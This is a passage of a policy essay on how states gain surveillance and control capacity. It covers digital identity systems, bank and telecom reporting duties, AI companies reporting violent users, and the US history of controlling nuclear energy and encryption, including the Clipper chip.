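A second system will build on this one from March 2027. In November 2026, eleven government and party bodies, including the central bank and the tax and customs administrations, issued rules for a "distributed digital identity" (Beijing Daily website, 2026). Users will hold credentials, such as a licence or a tax status, and present them when needed, as in the private designs described above. But verifiers will check the credentials through a blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter) run by an operator authorised by the Cyberspace Administration, and all participants must use the authorised service. The rules also encourage linking the system to the digital currency, tax, transport and customs, and using these identities for AI agents.

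Companies that provide the new identity service may not use verification records to profile people. The bodies that confirm identities, including the police ministry for individuals, must keep complete records of the authentication process and archive them for inspection. This duty clearly covers enrolment, but it is unclear whether it covers later uses. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China: New Digital ID Rules Deepen State Control Over Identity Online* (2026) points out that the identifiers are permanent and that the rules create no independent oversight. The group fears that the state could connect a person's finances, movements and online activity. The system would make that technically easier, but registration is voluntary here too, and nobody has yet used the system at scale.

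### Aadhaar

India started its identity programme, Aadhaar, in 2009 because many poor people had no document that officials elsewhere would accept, and because middlemen were collecting subsidised grain and public wages in the names of people who were dead or had never existed. The Unique Identification Authority of India takes a photograph, ten fingerprints and two iris scans from each applicant, compares them with everyone else's to catch duplicates, and issues a 12-digit number. It has issued about 1.4 billion of these numbers.

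In a typical check, a ration shop's machine sends the customer's number and fingerprint to the Authority, whose server returns a yes or a no. The Authority therefore learns which organisation asked about whom, and when. India's Aadhaar Act of 2016 forbids the Authority from recording the purpose of a check, but the name of a hospital or a bank often reveals it.

Officials soon found other uses for Aadhaar numbers, which nearly everyone had. They tied them to school meals, scholarships and pensions, then to income tax, bank accounts and mobile phones. Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act also allowed companies to use the number to establish a person's identity for any purpose, under any law or contract. Much of this was function creep, since people now needed a tool for delivering welfare in order to have a phone.

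The Supreme Court ruled on the programme in September 2018, a year after it had declared privacy a fundamental right. The judges voted four to one to uphold the Act for benefits paid from public funds, and they also upheld the link to income tax. The court struck down the compulsory links to bank accounts and phones and the part of section 57 that opened Aadhaar to private companies. It cut the time the Authority could keep authentication records from five years to six months, and it struck down a clause that let a senior civil servant order disclosure on national security grounds. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block.

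Parliament restored some of what the court had removed. A 2019 amendment let banks and phone companies offer Aadhaar as one voluntary way to identify customers. It also allowed disclosure for national security again, on the order of a more senior official than before, although the court had suggested involving a judge. In January 2025 the government amended its rules on "good governance" to let other private companies use Aadhaar authentication. The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) listed e-commerce, travel, hospitality and health among the services that would benefit. According to The Hindu's *UIDAI notifies rules for private entities to perform Aadhaar authentication* (2025), a company must submit its proposal to a national or state ministry, which refers it to the Authority.

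PWOnlyIAS (2025), an Indian exam-preparation site, says the new rules directly contradict the 2018 judgment. The government can answer that the court objected to private use based only on a contract, whereas each use now needs official approval under a statute. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the judges also worried about companies exploiting personal data, and a ministry's approval does little to prevent that.

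Private access to Aadhaar gives capability to the state as well as to companies, because a hotel that checks its guests through the Authority's server tells the Authority where they are staying. By September 2026 more than 600 organisations used the system and it handled about 100 million checks a day, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). The Authority is preparing for up to three times that. At the present rate, it holds around 18 billion records even if it deletes each one after six months.

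The Authority also offers offline verification, in which the holder shows a code that the Authority has signed and the verifier checks the signature without contacting the Authority's server. The Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026) reports that the Authority had signed up 300 organisations for this by November 2026. A hotel that needs only a guest's name or age would lose little by using it.

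The evidence on welfare is mixed, and much depends on what happens when a check fails. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran two large randomised trials. In Andhra Pradesh, biometric smartcards that predated Aadhaar's full rollout raised what households earned from a public works scheme by 24% and cut the share of funds that went missing by 41%, with no loss of access to the scheme. In Jharkhand, Aadhaar checks at ration shops did not reduce theft by themselves. About 23% of beneficiaries had not yet linked an Aadhaar number, and the checks cut their benefits by 10%. Theft fell when the state later used the transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop, but genuine recipients also lost food. A 2019 survey of about 147,000 households by the consultancy Dalberg found that 0.8% of people had lost a key service because of an Aadhaar problem.

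Central storage has also failed to keep personal data secure. In January 2018 a reporter for The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, paid 500 rupees (about $8) for a login that showed the name, address, photograph and phone number linked to any Aadhaar number she entered. The Authority replied that no fingerprints or iris scans had leaked, and filed a police complaint naming the reporter.

### Age checks in Britain, Australia and the European Union

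Age-check laws in these places rely far less on a central state server:

| Regime | Who makes the check | What reaches the state |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | The website or a private age-check company | No routine record of users, though the regulator can demand information |
| UK digital identity plan | Employers, using a state credential or another document | The state's own identity records, and possibly a log, depending on the design |
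| Australian minimum age for social media | The platform or its contractor | Figures on compliance, but no routine record of users |
| EU age-verification app | The website, using a proof of age on the user's phone | Enrolment data if a public body issues the proof, but not the sites visited |
| EU identity wallet | Any registered verifier | Which organisations ask for which data, but not each person's use |

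Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required sites with pornography, or with material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts several methods, including a photograph of an identity document, a credit card check and software that estimates age from a face. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The age-check industry's trade association reported an extra five million checks a day soon after the duty began. Many people avoided the checks, and Proton, which sells software that hides a user's location, reported a 1,400% increase in British sign-ups.

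The UK's digital identity plan gives the state a more direct role. In September 2025 the government announced that everyone starting a job would need a state digital identity by 2029. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, and in January 2026 the government dropped the requirement. Employers will still have to check new staff digitally, but they will also be able to use an electronic passport. For many migrants the check already runs through the state, because the employer enters a code on a Home Office website. The government's general login, One Login, is also centralised, and users rely on its promises about data retention. Biometric Update's *UK lays out privacy policy for One Login identity verification* reports that One Login deletes selfies used for identity checks after 30 days and will not use the data to profile people.

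Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that do not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike the British law, the Australian law forbids platforms to demand government identification, or use of the government-accredited digital identity system, unless they offer a reasonable alternative. Platforms must also destroy data collected for an age check once the data has served its purpose. By mid-January 2026 they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but that figure does not measure how many children stayed on or came back.

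These private checks could still leave records that the state could use. A government-funded trial of the technology, published before the Australian law took effect, found that some suppliers were building tools for regulators, police or coroners to retrace how a person had proved their age. No law required this, but the suppliers were guessing at what officials might want and were prepared to keep more data in case they were right.

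Private checks also leave sensitive documents with companies that protect them badly. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had reached a contractor's customer-support system and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of these had been sent in to appeal a decision about the user's age. The Chinese ministry's argument against letting every platform collect identity data applies here too, though a central state service is only one remedy.

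The European Commission released a first version of an age-verification app in July 2025 and chose Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain to test it. A user proves their age once, for example with an identity card or through a bank, and the app receives a batch of single-use proofs that show only that the user is over 18. The app gives a website one of these proofs, and the issuer doesn't learn which website received it. The Commission has planned to add zero-knowledge proofs, which would prevent an issuer and a website from working together to trace the user.

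The app is a forerunner of the EU identity wallet, which each member state must offer by the end of 2026. The wallet can hold a full identity, diplomas and licences as well as proof of age. Citizens can choose whether to use it, but very large online platforms that require users to identify themselves must accept it. Companies that want data from wallets must register and declare what they will ask for. The EU regulation forbids issuers from tracking how people use their credentials, but a group of cryptographers warned in 2024 that the signatures in the proposed design would let issuers and verifiers track this if they cooperated. The group urged the Commission to adopt anonymous credentials instead. Where a member state issues the credential and one of its own agencies verifies it, only the law prevents the state from comparing the issuer's records with the verifier's.

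## Duties on companies to keep records and report customers

A government can learn a great deal about people without running an identity server, by making companies collect the information. A law can order a bank or a phone company to identify its customers, keep records of what they do, look out for suspicious behaviour and hand over files, often without telling the customer. The company pays for most of the work, so the state gains capability without hiring many people.

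If a company only has to keep records, the state gets nothing until an officer asks for a particular file, and a judge can vet that request. But a company that must report customers without being asked gives the state the file before any judge has looked at the case.

### The Bank Secrecy Act

The US Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, largely to stop tax evaders and organised criminals from hiding money in foreign accounts. Despite its name, the Act makes banking less secret. Under the Act and its later amendments, a bank has to do the following:

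1. Collect each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify them.
2. Keep most of the required records for five years.
3. File a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day.
4. Monitor accounts, and file a suspicious activity report, usually within 30 days, if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime or has no apparent lawful purpose.
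5. Keep the suspicious activity report secret from the customer.

The law also protects the bank if a customer sues over a report. Someone whose bank suddenly closes their account can't find out whether a report exists, let alone correct it. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutional privacy interest in records their bank holds, so the government needs no warrant for them. Congress gave customers some protection in 1978 but exempted these reports.

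The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. The latter figure is about 13,000 a day, and is up from 4.3 million in 2022. The $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports has never changed, though $10,000 in 1970 was worth more than $80,000 in today's money, so inflation has widened the law's reach without any vote in Congress.

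Banks also have good reason to report too much. Let p be the chance that a customer is a criminal whom the authorities will later catch, F the fine for having missed them, and c the cost of filing a report. A bank that wants to minimise its costs files whenever

p × F > c

If filing a report costs a bank $300 and the fine for failing to report a criminal is $3 million, the bank should report any customer with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a criminal. Almost all of its reports will then concern innocent people. The economist Előd Takáts called this the problem of crying wolf, where higher fines can produce so many reports that investigators learn less from them. Banks have little to fear from filing a report that leads nowhere. But FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank.

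### What the reports achieve

Only a small share of the reports seem to lead to anything. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks about their 2017 filings and found that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2024 that investigators had looked at only about 5% of the cash reports. The 4% figure probably understates how many reports are used, since a bank can't tell when an agent reads one without calling. But few reports seem to concern known suspects. Subjects of the five FBI programmes in FinCEN's review appeared in about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the total.

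Authorities are estimated to recover only a small share of criminal money. In 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that they seize or freeze less than 1% of laundered money, and probably around 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU states ultimately confiscated 1.1% of criminal proceeds. The researcher Ronald Pol calculated in 2020 that the worldwide anti-money-laundering system intercepts less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs companies over a hundred times the amount recovered. These figures all depend on guesses about the size of the criminal economy, and none includes crimes that people never attempted because banks were watching.

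The authorities reply that the reports are useful long after banks file them. FinCEN says that 464 agencies can use its search tool and that officials searched the data 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, mostly through their own agencies' systems. Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators searched it in 94% of their cases. Reports were linked to 47.6% of the FBI's active investigations in its organised crime and drugs programme and to 15.1% of those in international terrorism. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 91% called the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that response rates are low.

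These links don't prove that the cases needed the reports, since anyone who handles a lot of cash will have some on file. Only 11.7% of the tax service's new criminal investigations began with a report, whereas 88.6% involved a main subject who already had one. Investigators mostly use the database to look up people they already suspect, and only occasionally to find new suspects. That is useful, but it depends on keeping files on millions of innocent people, because nobody knows in advance whom an investigator will look up.

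The library also serves more purposes than it once did. Congress extended the system to drug money in the 1980s and to terrorism in 2001, and FinCEN now lists cartels and pressure on Iran among its priorities. In March 2025, FinCEN ordered money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30 postcodes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. Judges blocked the order for some businesses that sued. Most of this function creep had a basis in statute, so legislators largely chose it.

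### The EU's Data Retention Directive

After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU required every phone and internet provider to keep records of its customers' communications. The Data Retention Directive of 2006 covered who contacted whom, when, for how long, with what device and, for mobile phones, from where, but not what people said. Each member state chose how long companies had to keep the records, between six months and two years, and which crimes were serious enough for police to use them. The companies held the records themselves, whereas in the American programme the National Security Agency copied telephone records in bulk.

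Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the rules in Dublin, and more than 11,000 people brought a similar case in Austria. The EU Court of Justice heard the two cases together and annulled the directive in April 2014. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically the whole population of Europe, including people with no conceivable link to a crime, and that such records allow very precise conclusions about a person's private life. The directive also set no clear limits on official access and did not require a court or independent body to approve requests. It did not tie the storage period to how useful the data was, demand strong enough security or require the data to stay in the EU.

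Many governments kept their national versions, and the court has been deciding since then what they may contain. In 2016 it rejected blanket retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime. Later rulings, mainly in 2020 and 2024, let a member state require companies to keep:

- the identity details of all their subscribers
- the internet addresses assigned to all their users, for a limited time
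- traffic and location data for particular groups or places, to fight serious crime
- traffic and location data for everyone, while the country faces a genuine, serious threat to national security, for a limited time and subject to independent review
- data they already hold, when an authority orders them to freeze it for an investigation

The 2024 ruling even allowed France to use internet addresses to pursue people who share copyrighted films, so long as companies store the addresses separately from data that reveals more about a person's life. The court now allows some of the record-keeping it ruled out in 2014, partly because an internet address is sometimes the only lead in a case of online child abuse. That is a strong argument for keeping internet addresses, but the case for keeping every kind of record is weaker. A study by the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg found no sign that German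 police solved fewer crimes after Germany's constitutional court struck down its retention law in 2010. In December 2025 the German justice ministry proposed a law that would require providers to keep only internet addresses, for three months.

### Wiretap access and Salt Typhoon

The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires phone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out wiretaps. When police bring a court order, the company must be able to isolate one customer's calls and the data about them, and deliver both. Regulators extended the duty to broadband and many internet phone services in 2005. The law limits wiretaps by requiring a company employee to activate each one inside the network, and it does not require companies to decrypt messages for which they have no key.

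Critics had long warned that anyone who broke into a phone network's wiretap system could use it. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders turned on the wiretap functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In late 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers working for China, known as Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of at least nine American telecommunications companies. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service can use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI has found.

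CALEA was only partly responsible for the intrusion. The hackers exploited weaknesses in ordinary network equipment, and phone companies would keep call records for billing even without a wiretap law. But the law required companies to build a wiretapping capability that was unusually valuable to hackers who could reach it, and that capability helped a state other than the one that had ordered it. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA also obliges companies to secure their networks against break-ins. It withdrew the ruling that November, after a change of leadership, and said it would rely on cooperation with the industry instead.

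### AI companies and dangerous users

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a bank, and some talk about killing. In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in and around a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account the year before. It considered alerting the Canadian authorities then but contacted the police only after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's leaders later apologised. British Columbia and the local school board sued the company in September. The case centres on a duty to warn, which no court has ever applied to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026).

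Anthropic has since reported users of its Claude chatbot voluntarily. In August 2026 it told San Francisco police about a man who had allegedly threatened its chief executive and claimed to own a rifle. He said he was joking, and police neither charged nor detained him, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) reports that a woman in Florida now faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) notes that the company has published no threshold for either referral.

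Neither the United States nor Canada has a general law that requires AI companies to report dangerous users. US law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. OpenAI filed about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025. Another US law allows, but doesn't require, providers to disclose messages in a life-threatening emergency. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled.

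### Proposals since Tumbler Ridge

Canada's main proposal is Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. The bill would require a chatbot to break off the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being. The company would have to disclose the criteria, "if any", that it uses to decide when to notify the police, and how often it has notified them. None of the bill's chatbot duties would require the company to notify the police.

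The bill could still lead to such a duty. Regulations could add measures for handling violent threats, and GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, says the new regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police. The bill's rules for social media include two features taken from banking law. Companies must keep certain violent or extremist posts for a year after removing them, and when they tell a user what they have done about a post, they may not reveal that they have reported it to the police. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year.

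California passed a law in 2025 that requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. *AB 1988* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill that would also require monitoring for threats to other people. The first credible threat would trigger a warning. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop responding until a human moderator had read the conversation and decided what to do. The moderator could notify the authorities but would not have to, and the company's annual report to the state could not identify anyone. Because the bill would already require monitoring, a later legislature could create a reporting duty by making notification mandatory.

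*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), published by a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a mandatory duty to report clear threats, with an independent body of experts to decide difficult cases. Its argument rests partly on the fact that companies now decide for themselves what to report. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", according to The Logic. This is a fair point, since companies may lose customers if they report too much but face no obvious penalty if they report too little. The companies already scan conversations, so a narrow duty could save lives without creating a new surveillance system.

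Opponents doubt that a reporting duty would stay narrow. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says that even health professionals who know a patient's history struggle to assess threats. It adds that companies facing a legal duty would err on the side of reporting. Banks have the same problem when they report payments, but AI companies would be reporting private thoughts. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford quoted in the Dominican Republic Post article, says current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from a dangerous one.

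When few users are planning attacks, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one report in 1,100 will be correct. Human reviewers can discard most of the false alarms, but only by reading those 100,000 people's conversations. The law professor Emily Laidlaw told paNOW, a local Canadian news site, that police lack the capacity to receive reports of every suspicion, and that the federal government dropped a similar idea for online platforms in 2021 after a backlash.

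The Tumbler Ridge case supports both sides of the argument over a duty to report. According to CIGI, the police already knew about the killer's mental health crises and about guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. A report might have persuaded officers to act on what they knew, or they might have filed it without acting. The case for a duty is strongest when a user names a target, appears to have a weapon and talks of acting soon. An expert body would help with cases that fall just short of that, provided it deletes the files it decides not to pass on.

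An American law that required companies to search every conversation and report what they found would also face a constitutional challenge, because a company that searches on the government's orders can count as the government's agent and may need a warrant. Canada's bill does not order such reports, but an Epoch Times article on its AI provisions argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor and report users anyway. An opinion piece in The Tyee (2026) calls for binding rules for AI companies but rejects more efficient surveillance of users as the answer. One alternative is to limit the help a chatbot will give a would-be killer. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a coalition of American prosecutors urged AI companies to strengthen their safeguards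 against the planning of gun violence. When a chatbot refuses to advise on weapons for a school shooting, the police get no new data, but they also don't learn about the person who asked.

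## What happened when states controlled nuclear energy and cryptography

A government can also take control of a technology, instead of collecting information about the people who use it. The United States did this with nuclear energy starting in 1946. Until about 2000, it tried something similar with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It still controls nuclear material closely, but anyone with a phone now has encryption that the police often can't break.

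### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

At the end of the Second World War, the US Army controlled almost everything nuclear in the country, because it had run the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress transferred all of this to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Act also made it very hard for anyone else to enter the field:

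- Only the Commission could own a plant that produced fissile material, meaning the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. The exception was for research facilities too small to make enough for a weapon within a reasonable time.
- The Commission owned all fissile material in the country, including any that a private laboratory produced later. It paid compensation, and it could supply material for research or medicine, but never enough for a bomb.
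- Anyone who wanted to transfer more than a trivial amount of mined uranium needed a licence.
- A company needed a licence to use atomic energy, and no licence could cover an activity that produced fissile material as a by-product.
- Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons.

A reactor that runs on uranium turns some of it into plutonium, so under the rule on by-products no company could get a licence for a nuclear power station.

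The Act also controlled information. Most secrets begin when an official classifies a document, but what the Act called "restricted data" was secret from the moment it existed, so lawyers call it "born secret". The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or generating power from it, except what the Commission had cleared for publication. A physicist working alone with her own money could have restricted data in her notebook. If she passed it on with reason to believe it would help a foreign country, she faced up to ten years in prison. If she also meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death.

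Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government did. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld papers from publication, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

Since the state already had the bomb, the plants and most of the experts, the Act added little to its capability in absolute terms. It mainly stopped private companies from catching up, which kept the state's share close to 100%. This probably did companies little harm in 1946, when nobody had a commercial reactor to sell. The Act also directed the Commission to support private research and to refuse licences that would foster a monopoly. Companies ran many of the plants under contract, including General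 Electric, which operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Private engineers therefore learned the trade on government-owned equipment.

### How the nuclear monopoly loosened

Congress replaced the law in 1954 and allowed companies to build and run reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel and leased it to them. In August 1964, President Johnson signed a law that let companies own the fuel. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), he called state ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The law, the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), stated that it did not diminish the Commission's power to regulate the material, so a power company that owned its fuel still needed permission to hold it.

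The 1954 law had also given the Commission two jobs, to encourage nuclear power and to keep it safe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought the rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that split the Commission (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, opened in January 1975. The weapons programme and most of the research went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

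The state gave up its monopoly in steps over 28 years and kept control through licences. The U.S. Code's *42 USC 2061* still makes the government the exclusive owner of plants that produce fissile material, except those with a licence. The state never loosened its control of nuclear weapons, and no American company may own one.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to stop inventors in any field from disclosing their inventions. Nestor (2026) describes the procedure in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. The Patent Office screens every application against a list of sensitive subjects and sends the matches to a defence or other agency. If that agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Inventors who disobey can be fined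 or imprisoned. The current list is secret, but a list from 1971 included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons.

A secrecy order on a patent application lasts for a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. Some orders forbid only exports, while others require the inventor to store the application as a classified document. Patent Office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. The latest count, from the patent video *Your patent sucks*, is 6,543, with 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

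The great majority of orders cover work by the government or its contractors, so the Act mostly keeps secret what the state has already paid for. It still treats the few private inventors badly. They can ask for compensation, but a House of Representatives report in 1980 called that right "more illusory than real". They can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, though, as Nestor notes, they may not know why the agency objected. Few have challenged an order in court.

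George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, successfully protested a secrecy order on his encryption device. The Patent Office had imposed the order in 1978 at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The government lifted it within months, after an outcry from the university and the press.

### Encryption as a munition

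Governments dominated serious cryptography until the 1970s, when academics began to publish on it. By 1973, British intelligence had secretly discovered public-key encryption, the method that now protects most internet traffic. Secrecy kept Britain ahead by only a few years, because researchers at Stanford and MIT found the same ideas independently and began publishing them in 1976.

The US government's main remaining tool was export control. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that Americans could make and sell any encryption at home, but sending it abroad required a State Department licence under the same rules that covered rocket launchers. Posting free encryption software on the internet counted as an export. Software companies sold one product worldwide where they could, so limits on exports also weakened the encryption Americans used.

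In the early 1990s the government readily licensed only products with keys of about 40 bits or less. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker may have to try them all. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days on borrowed computers. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many values, too many for any computer to try one by one.

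### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it, so the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The chip contained a strong secret cipher and a way for police to decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use the chip and recalled the original model, and in return the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices at more than $1,000 each. Companies could export products containing the chip, unlike products with other strong encryption.

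The government called the scheme key escrow. It worked like this:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and its own secret unit key U. Two government agencies each held one half of the information needed to reconstruct U, and neither half was any use alone.
2. When two people made a call, their devices agreed on a fresh session key K, which encrypted that conversation.
3. Each chip also sent a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field.
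4. The chip at the other end refused to decrypt anything until it had received a valid field.
5. Police with a wiretap recorded both the call and the field. They unlocked the field with a key common to all the chips and read the serial number.
6. They took the serial number to the two agencies, combined the halves into U, used U to recover K, and decrypted the call.

The field had this structure, where E_F means encryption with the common key F and E_U encryption with the unit key:

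Field = E_F(serial number, E_U(K), checksum)

The serial number took up 32 bits, the encrypted session key 80 and the checksum 16. The receiving chip used the checksum to test whether the field belonged to the call.

Splitting each unit key between two agencies protected against a single dishonest official. It was less of a check on the government, because both agencies belonged to the executive branch. The scheme also covered the public's most important secrets but not the government's, because the government still protected its classified calls with separate NSA equipment whose keys were not held in escrow.

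Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, obtained a related device from the NSA and examined how it forced users to send the field. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the field contained K. It could test only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A sender could therefore generate false fields until one passed. The two callers could then use the strong cipher, and the police could not recover K from the field.

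The New York Times reported the flaw in 1994. The federal standards body, NIST (1994), replied that the chip still met its basic aim of secure communications with lawful wiretaps, and that nobody had to use it. The first point has some merit, because exploiting the flaw took effort and few callers would have bothered. But making the chip voluntary made the scheme hard to defend, because the criminals the government wanted to hear could buy something else. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip, which the government soon abandoned.

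### Bernstein and the end of the controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal district court in California agreed that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it is published, which American courts rarely allow.

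In May 1999, an appeals court panel upheld the result in *Bernstein v. United States* by two votes to one. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government changed its rules before they decided it. Mark and Scher are right that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and let programmers post open source code after notifying the government. Some controls remain, including those on exports to sanctioned countries.

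The lawsuit added pressure, but commercial interests probably mattered more. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were willing to supply it. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. Stopping American companies from selling what German or Israeli rivals could sell did little to keep encryption from anyone.

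The controls continued to do damage after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the old weakened keys, and that an attacker could trick browsers into using them. When the state could no longer control encryption openly, it pursued some of the same access in secret, where courts and customers had less chance to object. According to documents leaked in 2013, the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products.

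### Why nuclear control lasted

A nuclear bomb requires kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large plant. Inspectors can weigh the material and visit the plant. Encryption, by contrast, requires only a computer and some instructions. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which Americans could export freely, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

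Secrecy about nuclear weapons seems to have mattered less than control of fissile material. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secret data to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a design that experts judged workable. In 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case when others printed similar material. Mark and Scher note that no terrorist group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon, and suggest that the secrecy rules may have helped indirectly. Perhaps they did, but the scarcity of fissile material would also explain this.

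Companies pressed for looser rules in both cases. With nuclear energy, Congress could let them have reactors and fuel while the government still tracked the uranium. The Clipper chip was an attempt at a similar compromise for encryption, but buyers had no reason to prefer a product with a decryption key for police when they could get one without it.

The courts played a smaller part than campaigners for encryption sometimes suggest. The government won a temporary victory over The Progressive and suffered a more serious defeat over Bernstein's program, Snuffle, but neither case produced a final ruling. Bernstein did better in court because the government had a weaker argument against him. It is hard to persuade a court that publishing a program will cause grave harm when people can already download similar ones abroad.

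### Regulators that license without operating

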